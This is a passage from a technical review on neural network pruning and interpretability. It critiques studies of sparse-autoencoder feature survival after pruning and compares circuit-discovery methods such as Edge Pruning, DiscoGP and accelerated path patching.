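Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning in each of these comparisons, but it did not always preserve the model's predictions better. At 30% sparsity, Gemma 3's perplexity rose from 64 to 333 with magnitude pruning and to 822 with Wanda. Llama's perplexity rose from 18 to 2,583 when magnitude pruning removed half its weights, yet half its features apparently survived. Either a model can keep features it can no longer use, or this matching method overcounts the features that survive.

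### Starting from the same seed

An SAE starts training from random directions set by a number called the seed. When Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs on the same model with different seeds, only about 2–4% of the features matched in most cases, which they treat as the background rate. Matches between the original and lightly pruned models were 18 to 29 times as common, so the researchers conclude that their comparisons reflect real effects of pruning.

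Pruning seems unlikely to have produced that gap, because a pruned model can't resemble the original more closely than the original resembles itself. If two SAEs for one model share fewer than 4% of their features, SAEs for the original and a pruned copy should share no more than that, unless they have something else in common. That is probably the seed. Borobia and colleagues don't state which seeds they paired, but they used seed 0 as the reference for all comparisons between models, which suggests that both SAEs started from the same random directions.

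A short calculation shows how much a shared start could matter. Gemma 3's residual stream has 1,152 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always close to perpendicular. But suppose a feature starts as the same vector of length 1 in both SAEs, and training then moves the two copies a distance $m$ in unrelated directions, each perpendicular to the start. Their cosine similarity is

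$$\frac{1}{1 + m^2}$$

which stays above 0.7 until $m$ reaches about 0.65. The two copies could learn quite different things and still count as one surviving feature.

This worry has a precedent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report that Google DeepMind told them it had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection. They think earlier success in matching features between adjacent layers probably depended on the shared seed.

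A match rate of 2–4% between seeds is also unusually low. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs shared 42% of their features on a layer of Pythia-160M and 30% on a layer of Llama 3 8B. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature from one reappeared in another 75% of the time on average. Borobia and colleagues trained their SAEs on only 1.5 million tokens, repeated many times, while the Pythia SAEs were trained on 8 billion. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increases the overlap between seeds, so many of Borobia and colleagues' features may not have moved far from their random starting points.

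The survival rates still contain some information. They fall as pruning removes more weights, presumably because the two copies of a feature differ more when the SAEs are trained on less similar activations. Wanda's lead over magnitude pruning may therefore be real. But a rate of 67% doesn't mean that 67% of the model's features survived. Pairing an original model's SAE from one seed with a pruned model's SAE from another would be an easy check, since Borobia and colleagues already trained SAEs with three to five seeds for each condition.

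### Rare features and lost features

Rare features survived pruning more often than frequent ones, which was the study's most surprising result. The study divided each original model's features into five equal groups by how often they were active. In Gemma 3, with 30% of the weights removed by magnitude, 76.0% of the rarest group survived, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent group. In Llama, with Wanda at the same sparsity, the figures were 95.7% and 56.5%. Survival fell at every step from the rarest group to the most frequent in 11 of 17 comparisons.

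Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features depend on heavily shared weights, while rare features depend on more specialized weights that pruning is less likely to disrupt together. They advise anyone who wants to keep a safety-relevant feature to check how often it is active, because rare features are more likely to survive pruning.

A shared seed would explain the pattern more simply. Training adjusts a feature's direction only on tokens where the feature is among the 64 active ones, so a rare feature is adjusted less often and probably stays closer to its starting point. Its two copies would then match because neither had moved far from the starting point they shared. Between SAEs with different seeds, rarer features tend to match less often. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that reappeared in nearly every SAE were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, while features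 that almost never reappeared were active on 0.18%. Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest features were shared least, although the trend among the other features was mixed. The advice about safety-relevant features seems premature until someone repeats the comparison with different seeds.

The opposite mistake is possible too, because a feature without a match may not be lost. Suppose one SAE has three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has these three:

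$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

The features within each set are perpendicular to one another, and both sets span the same space. But no feature in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so none counts as surviving by the 0.7 standard. Gerasimov and colleagues found something like this in GPT-2. The features that failed to reappear were concentrated in a lower-dimensional part of the activation space, and SAEs with other seeds found much the same part but divided it into different features. An SAE trained after pruning could likewise describe unchanged activations with new features.

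### Whether surviving features matter more

Borobia and colleagues also tested whether features that survive pruning are more important to the model. They ablated the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched features one at a time and measured the KL divergence between the model's output before and after each ablation. In the original Gemma 3, the KL divergence averaged 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched. The largest difference between the two groups in any model was 1.2%, and they conclude that survival doesn't predict causal importance.

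The procedure for removing a feature also changes other parts of the activation vector. It encodes the vector with an SAE, sets one feature to zero, decodes the result and inserts it into the model in place of the original vector. As described, these steps do not add back what the SAE failed to reconstruct. The SAEs left between 36% and 41% of the variance in the original models' activations unexplained.

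That reconstruction error alone could account for most of the measured effect. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, replaced the residual stream at one layer of a pruned Gemma 2 2B with an SAE's reconstruction, without removing any feature, and measured a KL divergence of 0.114. Their SAE left 13% of the variance unexplained. The reconstructions in Borobia and colleagues' experiment left about three times as much unexplained, so divergences of 0.5 to 0.9 are not surprising.

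A single feature also affects few tokens. Gemma 3's SAE has 9,216 features and uses 64 on each token, so an average feature is active on fewer than two tokens of a 256-token prompt, and a rare feature is often active on none. Setting a feature to zero changes nothing if it is inactive throughout the prompt, but the measurement still includes the full reconstruction error. If that error contributes 0.690, one feature adds 0.005 and another adds 0.010, the totals are 0.695 and 0.700. These differ by less than 1%, although the second feature has twice the effect of the first.

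The remedy is simple. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, usually add the error back after changing a feature:

$$(\hat x - z_i d_i) + (x - \hat x) = x - z_i d_i$$

The activation then differs from the original only by the feature's own contribution. Without this correction, the near-equal averages don't show whether surviving features matter more. Gerasimov and colleagues removed many features at once and found that the model's predictions suffered much less from losing features that don't reappear across seeds than from losing those that do. This held even when they removed four times as many of the unstable features to make up for their lower activity.

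### An old autoencoder on a pruned model

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so people who prune a model would like to keep using its existing SAE. Borobia and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's published SAEs on pruned Gemma models. The SAE for Gemma 3 left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the original model, 2.4% after Wanda removed half the weights, and 7.7% after magnitude pruning removed half. For Gemma 2, the figures were 26.7%, 37.3% and 53.3%. They conclude that existing SAEs remain usable on models pruned by up to 50% with Wanda.

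But Gemma 3's perplexity at that point was 34,020, so the SAE was accurately reconstructing the activations of a model that could no longer predict text. Good reconstruction shows that the SAE can still describe the activations, but the features could have lost their connection to anything the model does.

After pruning half the weights of Gemma 2 2B with Wanda, Gupte and colleagues compared an SAE trained before pruning with a new one trained on the pruned model. In the residual stream, the old SAE explained 86.7% of the variance and the new one 88.3%. They take this as evidence that retraining is often unnecessary. But the new SAE used about 4,659 features per token, while the old one used 82. The new SAE therefore isn't sparse, and the comparison doesn't show how the old SAE would perform against a good new one.

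### Perturbation energy

A theory of when an old SAE should keep working comes from Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*. Take a linear layer with input $u$ and output $x = Wu$. Pruning changes the weights by $\Delta W$, which moves the output to $x' = x + \delta$, where $\delta = \Delta W u$. If $f(x)$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$, its error on the pruned model is

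$$x' - f(x') = [x - f(x)] + \delta + [f(x) - f(x')]$$

The first bracket is the error the SAE already had. Assume that the SAE's output never moves more than $L$ times as far as its input does. The last bracket is then no longer than $L\|\delta\|$, so

$$\|x' - f(x')\| \le \|x - f(x)\| + (1 + L)\|\delta\|$$

Let $e^2$ be the SAE's average squared error on the original model and $\varepsilon^2$ the average of $\|\delta\|^2$. Squaring and averaging the inequality gives a limit of $(e + (1+L)\varepsilon)^2$ on the average squared error after pruning. Gupte and colleagues call $\varepsilon^2$ the perturbation energy. It equals

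$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Delta W\,\Sigma\,\Delta W^\top)$$

where $\Sigma$ contains the average product of each pair of inputs.

Magnitude pruning minimizes the sum of the squared weights it removes, which is the same formula with $\Sigma$ replaced by the identity matrix, so it treats all inputs as equally large and uncorrelated. Wanda keeps only the diagonal of $\Sigma$, which leaves out correlations between inputs. SparseGPT uses the whole matrix and approximately minimizes $\varepsilon^2$.

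Suppose a layer has two inputs whose mean squares are 4 and 1 and whose product averages 1.8. The first input is then usually about twice the second. The table compares three ways to cut weights that lead to a single output.

| Weights removed | Magnitude's cost | Wanda's cost | Perturbation energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the first input | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 on the second input | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
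| 1 on the first, −2 on the second | 5 | 8 | 0.8 |

Each measure selects a different cut. The last cut removes two weights and does the least damage, because their contributions, $u_1$ and $-2u_2$, nearly cancel. The inputs have a mean square of 4.84 along one direction and only 0.16 along the perpendicular one, and this cut changes the layer's response almost entirely along the second.

The theorem gives only an upper limit on damage, so more perturbation energy does not necessarily cause more damage, and two methods with equal energy may affect an SAE differently. Gupte and colleagues apply the theory only to unstructured pruning. The theory also covers only one layer at a time, whereas the residual stream contains the combined changes from every earlier layer.

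The assumption about $L$ also fails in their main experiments, which use Gemma Scope SAEs. The activation function of these SAEs, JumpReLU, outputs zero up to a threshold and then jumps to a positive value. A tiny change in the input can therefore switch a feature on at considerable strength, so no finite $L$ works for every input. The bound doesn't strictly apply to these SAEs, though the theory may still be a useful guide.

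### Ablating old features in pruned models

Gupte and colleagues pruned Gemma 2 2B and tested its existing SAEs at all 26 layers on several SAEBench measures, two of which involve ablating features. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) uses a simple classifier trained on biased examples, such as biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier learns to use gender to predict profession. SCR measures how much ablating the features most associated with gender improves the classifier's ability to tell professors from nurses when gender no longer helps. If its accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 90%, the score is $5/20 = 0.25$.

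Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether an ablation is selective. It trains a separate classifier for each of several classes, ablates the features most important to one class, and subtracts the average loss of accuracy on the other classes from the loss on that class. Higher scores are better on both tests. These are the averages at 50% sparsity, with ten features ablated at a time:

| Layers | Pruning method | Variance explained | SCR | TPP |
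|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (0–8) | None | 89.8% | 0.171 | 0.027 |
| | Magnitude | 84.2% | 0.113 | 0.019 |
| | Wanda | 87.9% | 0.149 | 0.019 |
| | SparseGPT | 87.3% | 0.133 | 0.020 |
| Middle (9–17) | None | 87.6% | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| | Magnitude | 77.8% | 0.130 | 0.009 |
| | Wanda | 85.1% | 0.240 | 0.030 |
| | SparseGPT | 82.8% | 0.210 | 0.026 |
| Late (18–25) | None | 86.8% | 0.389 | 0.068 |
| | Magnitude | 75.4% | 0.319 | 0.012 |
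| | Wanda | 85.7% | 0.374 | 0.052 |
| | SparseGPT | 83.9% | 0.361 | 0.055 |

Magnitude pruning usually does the most harm, as the theory suggests, and the harm is much greater on the ablation tests than in reconstruction. In the middle layers, magnitude pruning reduced explained variance by about a ninth, SCR by more than half and TPP by nearly four-fifths. There are exceptions, although Gupte and colleagues write that there are none. In layers 22 and 23, for example, SCR was higher after magnitude pruning than in the unpruned model.

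The theory is less successful at distinguishing Wanda from SparseGPT, so perturbation energy seems more reliable for identifying a bad method than for ranking two good ones. SparseGPT had lower perturbation energy than Wanda in all three groups of layers (20.7 against 21.2 in the middle layers, where magnitude pruning had 47.1), but Wanda preserved more of the explained variance and had the higher SCR in every group.

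Gupte and colleagues also conclude that the middle layers are the most vulnerable. This holds for SCR, but with magnitude pruning the late layers lost slightly more of their explained variance and TPP. The middle layers had the lowest perturbation energy, and Gupte and colleagues explain their vulnerability by damage passed on from earlier layers. This explanation is incomplete because the residual stream passes that damage on to the late layers as well.

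They used this idea to prune early layers less and later ones more, while removing half the weights overall. This lowered perplexity from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT. They don't report SAEBench scores for these models, so the gain may be unrelated to features.

The effect of pruning varied between models. At the same sparsity, magnitude pruning reduced the variance the SAEs explained from 94.8% to 55.9% in Pythia-70M, but only from 98.4% to 97.9% in Mistral-7B, where only three layers were tested. In Gemma 2 9B, magnitude pruning halved TPP, while Wanda reduced it by about a third.

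### Effects on the model's output

SCR and TPP scores show whether the SAE still separates concepts in the activations, but not whether the pruned model uses those concepts. Gupte and colleagues present them as tests of whether a feature still has its causal effect on the model's behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues designed both tests to use stored activations and separate classifiers, without running the rest of the model. A classifier can respond to a feature that later layers ignore, just as a linear map could use the idle gender neuron in the earlier example.

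Comparing scores between two models is also risky, because the scores depend on how well the classifiers work in each model. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs for a randomly initialized model had higher TPP scores than SAEs for the trained model, and warned against comparing such different models. A pruned model is much closer to its original, but some of the change in its scores could still come from the classifiers.

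Another SAEBench test, RAVEL, does measure the model's output. It copies the values of selected features from one name to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Ideally the model then places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

Gupte and colleagues (2025) ran this test on the pruned Gemma 2 2B. In the residual stream, the old SAE scored 0.57 to 0.60 on three attributes of cities and 0.78 to 0.87 on three attributes of Nobel laureates. The newly trained SAE did better on cities and worse on laureates. The old features can therefore still change a pruned model's answers fairly selectively.

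Because the unpruned model was not tested, we don't know how much of this control pruning removed. RAVEL also uses several thousand examples and the model under test to learn which features to copy, so the features that control an answer after pruning may not be the ones that controlled it before. To test whether a feature kept its effect, one would have to choose it in the original model, make the same change to it in both models, and compare how their outputs change.

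## Finding circuits by pruning

The methods described so far produce a smaller network to replace the original. In circuit discovery, researchers remove connections from a model until few remain except those needed for one behaviour, and they offer what is left as an explanation of how the original model produces that behaviour.

A circuit only has to do one task, whereas a compressed model has to handle text of every kind. A circuit also normally keeps the original weights, because retraining, which is often part of compression, could create a mechanism that the original model never had. A compressed model has to run on its own, but *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that circuit discovery tests a subnetwork by patching in other activations in place of those from the removed parts. These activations usually come from running the full model on a second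 input, so a circuit with a thousandth of the connections can take more computation than the original.

### One feature at a time

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, changed the aim while hardly changing the method. They wanted to know how an image network computes the activation of a single filter, which produces one channel of a layer's output. A filter contains one small grid of weights, called a kernel, for each channel it reads, so each kernel is a connection between two channels. They scored a kernel by the average of

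$$\left|a\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\right|$$

where $a$ is the kernel's output and $f$ is the activation of the target filter. This estimates how much the target would change without the kernel. Compression methods had used the same score with the training loss in place of $f$. Hamblin and colleagues kept the highest-scoring kernels, set the others to zero and didn't retrain.

One filter in the third layer of AlexNet depends on 12,864 kernels, and a circuit of 13 produced highly correlated activations. That is small enough to draw in full, and the filter turned out to respond mainly to a magenta dot. (Correlation ignores scale, so a circuit that halved every activation would still score perfectly.)

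They also studied a filter that responds to both terriers' faces and metal cylinders. A circuit pruned to preserve the response to terriers lost the response to cylinders sooner, and the reverse was true of a circuit pruned for cylinders. This difference disappeared when they pruned two circuits for random mixtures of the same images. The filter therefore seems to produce its two responses through partly separate routes, and the kernels these routes share are mostly in the first layer.

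### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit a model uses to choose between two names, and proposed three criteria for a circuit. A circuit should do the task as well as the whole model (faithfulness), contain everything the model uses for the task (completeness) and be as small as possible (minimality).

*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a circuit is complete by removing it and running the rest of the model, which should fail if the circuit is complete. The table applies this test to three tiny networks on an input where every unit is 1, with removed units set to 0. Each full network outputs 1.

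| Network | Circuit | Output of circuit | Output of the rest | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ OR $B$ | $A$ | 1 | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| $A$ OR $B$ | $A$, $B$ | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| $A$ AND $B$ | $A$ | 0 | 0 | no | yes | – |
| ($A$ OR $B$) AND $C$ | $A$, $C$ | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |

The last circuit passes all three tests but leaves out $B$, the backup for $A$. Wang and colleagues' own definition of completeness is stricter and would catch the omission. It requires that deleting any set of components $K$ from the circuit $C$ has the same result as deleting it from the whole model $M$, so that

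$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

is small for every $K$ within the circuit, where $F$ is performance on the task. Deleting $A$ takes the circuit's output to 0 but leaves the full network's at 1. The drawback is the number of sets to check. Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they tested only a sample.

Researchers also measure faithfulness in several ways. Yu and colleagues use accuracy on the task. Others use the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use the share of the model's preference for the right answer that the circuit recovers:

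$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the right answer's lead in logits, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. If the lead is 3 in the full model, −3 with everything ablated and 2.4 in the circuit, then $f = 5.4/6 = 0.9$. A circuit with a lead of 3.6, larger than the full model's, scores 1.1. This can happen if the circuit leaves out components that normally reduce the lead, such as the Negative Name Movers.

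All these measures compare outputs, so a faithful circuit in this sense may still respond differently to interventions.

### How Edge Pruning works

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, search for a circuit by gradient descent. An edge is a connection from one component's output to another's input. Their method has five steps.

1. **Separating the connections.** A transformer adds every component's output to the shared residual stream, so nobody can hide one output from a single later component. Edge Pruning keeps a list of all the outputs and adds up a separate input for each component.

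2. **Preparing a corrupted input.** Each example comes with a second version that has a different answer, such as the same sentence with other names. The full model runs on this version, and the method stores each component's output.

3. **Adding masks.** Each edge from component $j$ to component $i$ gets a mask $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. The input to component $i$ is then

$$\sum_j \left[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\right]$$

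where $y_j$ is the output of $j$ on the real input and $\tilde y_j$ its output on the corrupted one. If these are 5 and 1, a mask of 0.75 passes on 4. A mask of 0 removes the edge by replacing the real value with the corrupted one.

4. **Training the masks.** The model's weights stay frozen. The loss is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the masked model's, plus a penalty for missing the sparsity target:

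$$\lambda_1(t - s) + \lambda_2(t - s)^2$$

Here $s$ is the current sparsity and $t$ is the target, which rises gradually from zero. Training also increases $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ while sparsity is below the target, so the pressure to remove edges grows. Sparsity usually settles a little below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues often set the final target above 1, which no network can reach. Each component also has its own mask, which can switch off all its outgoing edges at once. Without these extra masks, training tended to stall at low sparsity.

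5. **Rounding.** The average of the masks determines how many edges to keep, and the method finds the threshold that keeps that number. Masks of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 average 0.5, so the first two edges stay.

During training, each mask is sampled from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1, which limits the damage from rounding. But an edge with a final mask of 0.2 still passes on a fifth of its real value, and rounding the mask to 0 removes that contribution.

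### Edge Pruning on GPT-2

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with two earlier methods. ACDC tests edges one after another and removes those with little effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once. These are the results for choosing between two names in GPT-2 small, with 96.6% of the edges removed:

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
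|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Guessing between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69, so neither earlier method found a usable circuit at this size. Edge Pruning matched ACDC's best comparable circuit with 2.65 times fewer edges. Its advantage was smaller on easier tasks, such as a version of this one with a single sentence template.

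Bhaskar and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to comparing mechanisms. They deleted each edge of a circuit, once from the circuit and once from the full model, and measured how far the predictions moved from the intact model's. Edges that mattered in the full model also mattered in the circuit, and the two effects were almost linearly related. Deleting some other edges had no effect in the full model but a small effect in the circuit, perhaps because the circuit had lost their backups. This is the same failure as with $A$ and $C$ in the table above. Bhaskar and colleagues advise checking any finding about a circuit on the full model.

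The choice of edges also varied with the random seed. Across 12 seeds, circuits for the same task had very similar sparsity and faithfulness, but any two circuits usually shared only 50% to 70% of the edges that appeared in at least one of them. If the two circuits are the same size, each shares about two-thirds to four-fifths of its edges with the other.

### Known circuits and a larger model

A better check is to test the method on a model whose circuit is already known. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer. Edge Pruning perfectly recovered the circuits of two Tracr models, one that reverses a list and one that calculates the proportion of x's so far. These models have only two or three layers and contain little besides the program, so their circuits are much easier to find than those in a trained language model. Bhaskar and colleagues also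 needed different training settings for each program.

They then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 small, on the task of evaluating Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They found one circuit for prompts that gave an instruction and another for prompts that gave three solved examples.

| | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
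|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

The instruction circuit's accuracy was less than 3 points below the model's, but its answers differed from the model's on 10% of the questions. As with compressed models, most of the changes don't show up in the accuracy score.

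Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model uses largely the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. The overlap is about 1,700 times what chance would produce, but chance is a low standard because any two circuits that process these expressions and output "True" or "False" would probably share many edges. A circuit for a different task with the same words would be a better comparison.

A thousand edges are also too many to understand easily. Bhaskar and colleagues explained only a small region, in which one head attends from "and" or "or" to the operand before it, and a later head attends from the next operand to the operator. They suggest that the two heads together compute the value of the expression, but haven't tested this by intervention. Finding each circuit took about 35 hours on 32 high-end GPUs.

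### Pruning weights and edges together

An edge can survive even if most of the weights in the components it connects are irrelevant to the task. Yu and colleagues' method, DiscoGP, therefore learns a mask for every weight as well as every edge. Each mask is exactly 0 or 1 when the network runs, while gradients pass through a continuous approximation, so no final rounding is needed. The loss has three parts:

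$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s\,\mathcal L_{\text{sparse}}$$

The faithfulness term rewards the circuit for giving the model's answer. The completeness term reverses every mask and rewards the rest of the network for assigning equal probability to all possible answers. The sparsity term penalizes the share of weights and edges that remain. In 2026, *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* applied the same method to models that process sound.

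DiscoGP sets removed parts to zero instead of patching them. On the task with two names, where guessing gives 50%, Yu and colleagues found:

| Method | Weights kept | Edges kept | Circuit's accuracy | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning whole components | 71.1% | 100% | 99.2% | 57.8% |
| ACDC | 100% | 2.5% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| DiscoGP, edges only | 100% | 3.0% | 100% | 57.5% |
| DiscoGP, both | 1.8% | 2.0% | 100% | 49.2% |

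Yu and colleagues conclude that circuits found by patching, including Wang and colleagues', are not faithful. They argue that patching is too lenient because the inserted values retain much of the original information. On this task, an edge's activations on the real and corrupted inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.996.

That similarity doesn't show that a patched edge still carries the answer. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a similarity of 0.9998, yet if the second number indicates which name is right, they give opposite answers. A patched edge does retain everything the two sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. Patching therefore finds the parts that distinguish one name from the other, whereas zeroing finds the parts that can produce a name without the rest of the network. So it makes sense that DiscoGP kept every MLP layer and more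 of the early attention heads.

ACDC's result is also hard to interpret because ACDC chose its edges by patching, but Yu and colleagues tested them by zeroing. Neither ACDC's circuit nor the rest of the model could do the task, as with $A$ in the AND gate, so ACDC's low score in the last column isn't evidence of completeness. A later section discusses whether DiscoGP's millions of masks find an existing circuit or build one.

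### Why compression pruning leaves larger circuits

An ordinary compression method might be a faster way to find circuits. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) tested this using FLAP, the fluctuation-based method of An and colleagues, to remove whole attention heads. It compared FLAP with an automated version of path patching, which works backwards from the output and keeps the heads that matter. In GPT-2 small, the path-patching circuits were at least 48% smaller than FLAP circuits with equal performance.

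FLAP scores a head by its weights and its activations on the task's prompts, whether or not those activations depend on the information that determines the answer. A head that processes grammar or punctuation can therefore score higher than one that identifies the right name. For example, FLAP often removed induction heads, which respond only to repetition. It also scores each head separately, so a head's score doesn't reflect whether other heads depend on its output.

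Contrastive-FLAP, the version Andersen and colleagues propose, replaces the activation in the score with the difference between activations on the real and corrupted prompts:

$$|W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corrupted}}\|_2$$

With equal weights, a head whose activation is 10 on both prompts scores 0, and one whose activation changes from 0 to 3 scores 3. Scoring by activation size would rank the first head higher. At equal performance, the gap between contrastive and path-patching circuits was as small as 4% on one task. Some of the smaller gaps may come from the search, which tried sparsity only in steps of 0.1.

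Contrastive scoring has the opposite weakness, since it can miss a head that the task needs but whose activation is the same on both prompts. Andersen and colleagues therefore combine the heads that either method keeps, then run path patching on those heads alone. They call this Accelerated Path Patching (APP). The results below are for the two-name task in GPT-2 small, with sparsity chosen automatically. Performance is the share of the right name's original lead that the circuit restores.

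| Method | Heads | Performance | Path-patching heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path patching | 21 | 97% | – |
| FLAP | 49 | 94% | 81% |
| Contrastive-FLAP | 22 | 67% | 76% |
| Both combined | 54 | 93% | 90% |
| APP | 19 | 82% | 86% |

Across four models and five tasks, the combined step removed 56% to 74% of the heads, and APP used 2.5 to 15 times less computation than path patching alone. Its performance averaged 70%, compared with 76% for path patching alone. Path patching can't recover a head that the first step has removed. The method covers only attention heads and leaves the MLP layers running.

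### Benchmark standings

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark compares methods on four tasks and four language models, and tests circuits of many sizes. It uses two scores based on $f$. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) averages $f$ over circuit sizes, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) averages the gap between $f$ and 1, so the best score is zero. CMD suits studies of how a model works, because it penalizes a circuit for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse.

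EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages gradients at several points between the real and corrupted inputs, was the best of the original baselines overall. Li and Janson's method of learning masks was close behind on CMD but needed too much memory for the larger models. Edge Pruning was not among these baselines. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to contain a known circuit. The best method ranked a true edge above a false one 81% of the time, far from the perfect recovery on Tracr's programs.

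A 2025 competition based on the benchmark added Edge Pruning to the comparison. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used EAP-IG's scores as the starting values for Edge Pruning's masks, then averaged the result with three versions of EAP. This raised the average CPR across three combinations of model and task from 1.59 for EAP-IG to 1.83, while the average CMD stayed at 0.03. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that this entry had the best CPR scores. Another entry, which discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data, did especially well on CMD.

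A CPR of 1.83 means that the circuits' outputs favored the right answer nearly twice as strongly as the full model's, on average across sizes. These circuits do the task well, but they describe the model less accurately than circuits that score 1 at every size.

Researchers have since tried other search methods. *IBCircuit* (2026) injects adjustable random noise into the model and searches for the most compressed part that stays informative about the task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports good results on the benchmark with RelP, which replaces the averaged gradients in methods like EAP-IG.

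### Training a model to have a smaller circuit

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) changes the model while searching for a circuit, whereas the methods above keep it fixed. Each round ranks the remaining edges by their EAP-IG scores and removes the weakest 30%. It then trains a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that the pruned model reproduces the original model's predictions. If accuracy on the task falls by more than 5 points or perplexity on other text rises by more than 5%, the method undoes the round and tries a smaller cut. The next section covers methods that train models with sparse weights from the start.

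Across four tasks and eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, the condensed circuit was smaller than EAP-IG's in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Removing the adapter from the search gave larger circuits in 29 cases, so most of the gain came from changing the weights. The main comparisons don't include Edge Pruning, so we don't know how much of the difference a learned mask on the original weights would eliminate.

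Some of the circuits were small enough to test every subset of their edges, since 13 edges have only 8,192 subsets. Senthil Kumar did this for 19 circuits and found that 11 were exactly minimal. Most of the others had one to three unnecessary edges, though one had 12 edges when 3 were enough. Removing the whole circuit from the adapted model reduced accuracy on the two-name task from 99% to 52%, while removing the same number of random edges reduced it only to 98%.

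The condensed circuit belongs to the adapted model, and its edge count excludes whatever the adapter computes. Some evidence suggests that it still describes the original model. Its answers matched the original model's in 96.5% of test examples in the median run, and EAP-IG had already ranked nearly all of its edges highly in the original. For the two-name task in GPT-2, the condensed circuit used 24 heads, 17 of which have a role in Wang and colleagues' circuit. EAP-IG needed 61 heads on the original weights and included 25 of the 26 heads with known roles.

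A test of the signal that steers the Name Movers away from the subject was less reassuring. Senthil Kumar swapped this signal between sentences and checked whether the answer flipped as Wang and colleagues' account predicts. It flipped in 93.0% of cases in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in a circuit found on the original weights and 64.5% in the unmodified model, so the condensed circuit matches the published explanation more closely than GPT-2 itself does. GPT-2 may have other routes to the answer that condensation removed. If so, the condensed circuit is easier to understand partly because it omits some of what GPT-2 does.

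## Whether sparse networks are easier to understand

Condensation produced a smaller circuit in GPT-2. The expectation that a smaller circuit, or a sparser network, will be easier to understand combines four claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The network has fewer parts | A count of the remaining units or weights |
| Its parts form modules | Groups of units with stronger connections inside and weaker ones between them than in a shuffled network |
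| Each part has a clearer meaning | Short descriptions of single units or weights that hold on new inputs |
| A person can explain its behaviour | Correct predictions, based on the explanation, about new inputs or interventions |

Pruning guarantees that a network has fewer parts, but not that it is easier to understand. Suppose a network stores two properties $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1, in separate units. A smaller network can store both in one unit, $w = p + 2q$, which takes the values 0 to 3 and loses no information. But finding $p$ now requires checking whether $w$ is odd.

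### Fewer units or fewer connections

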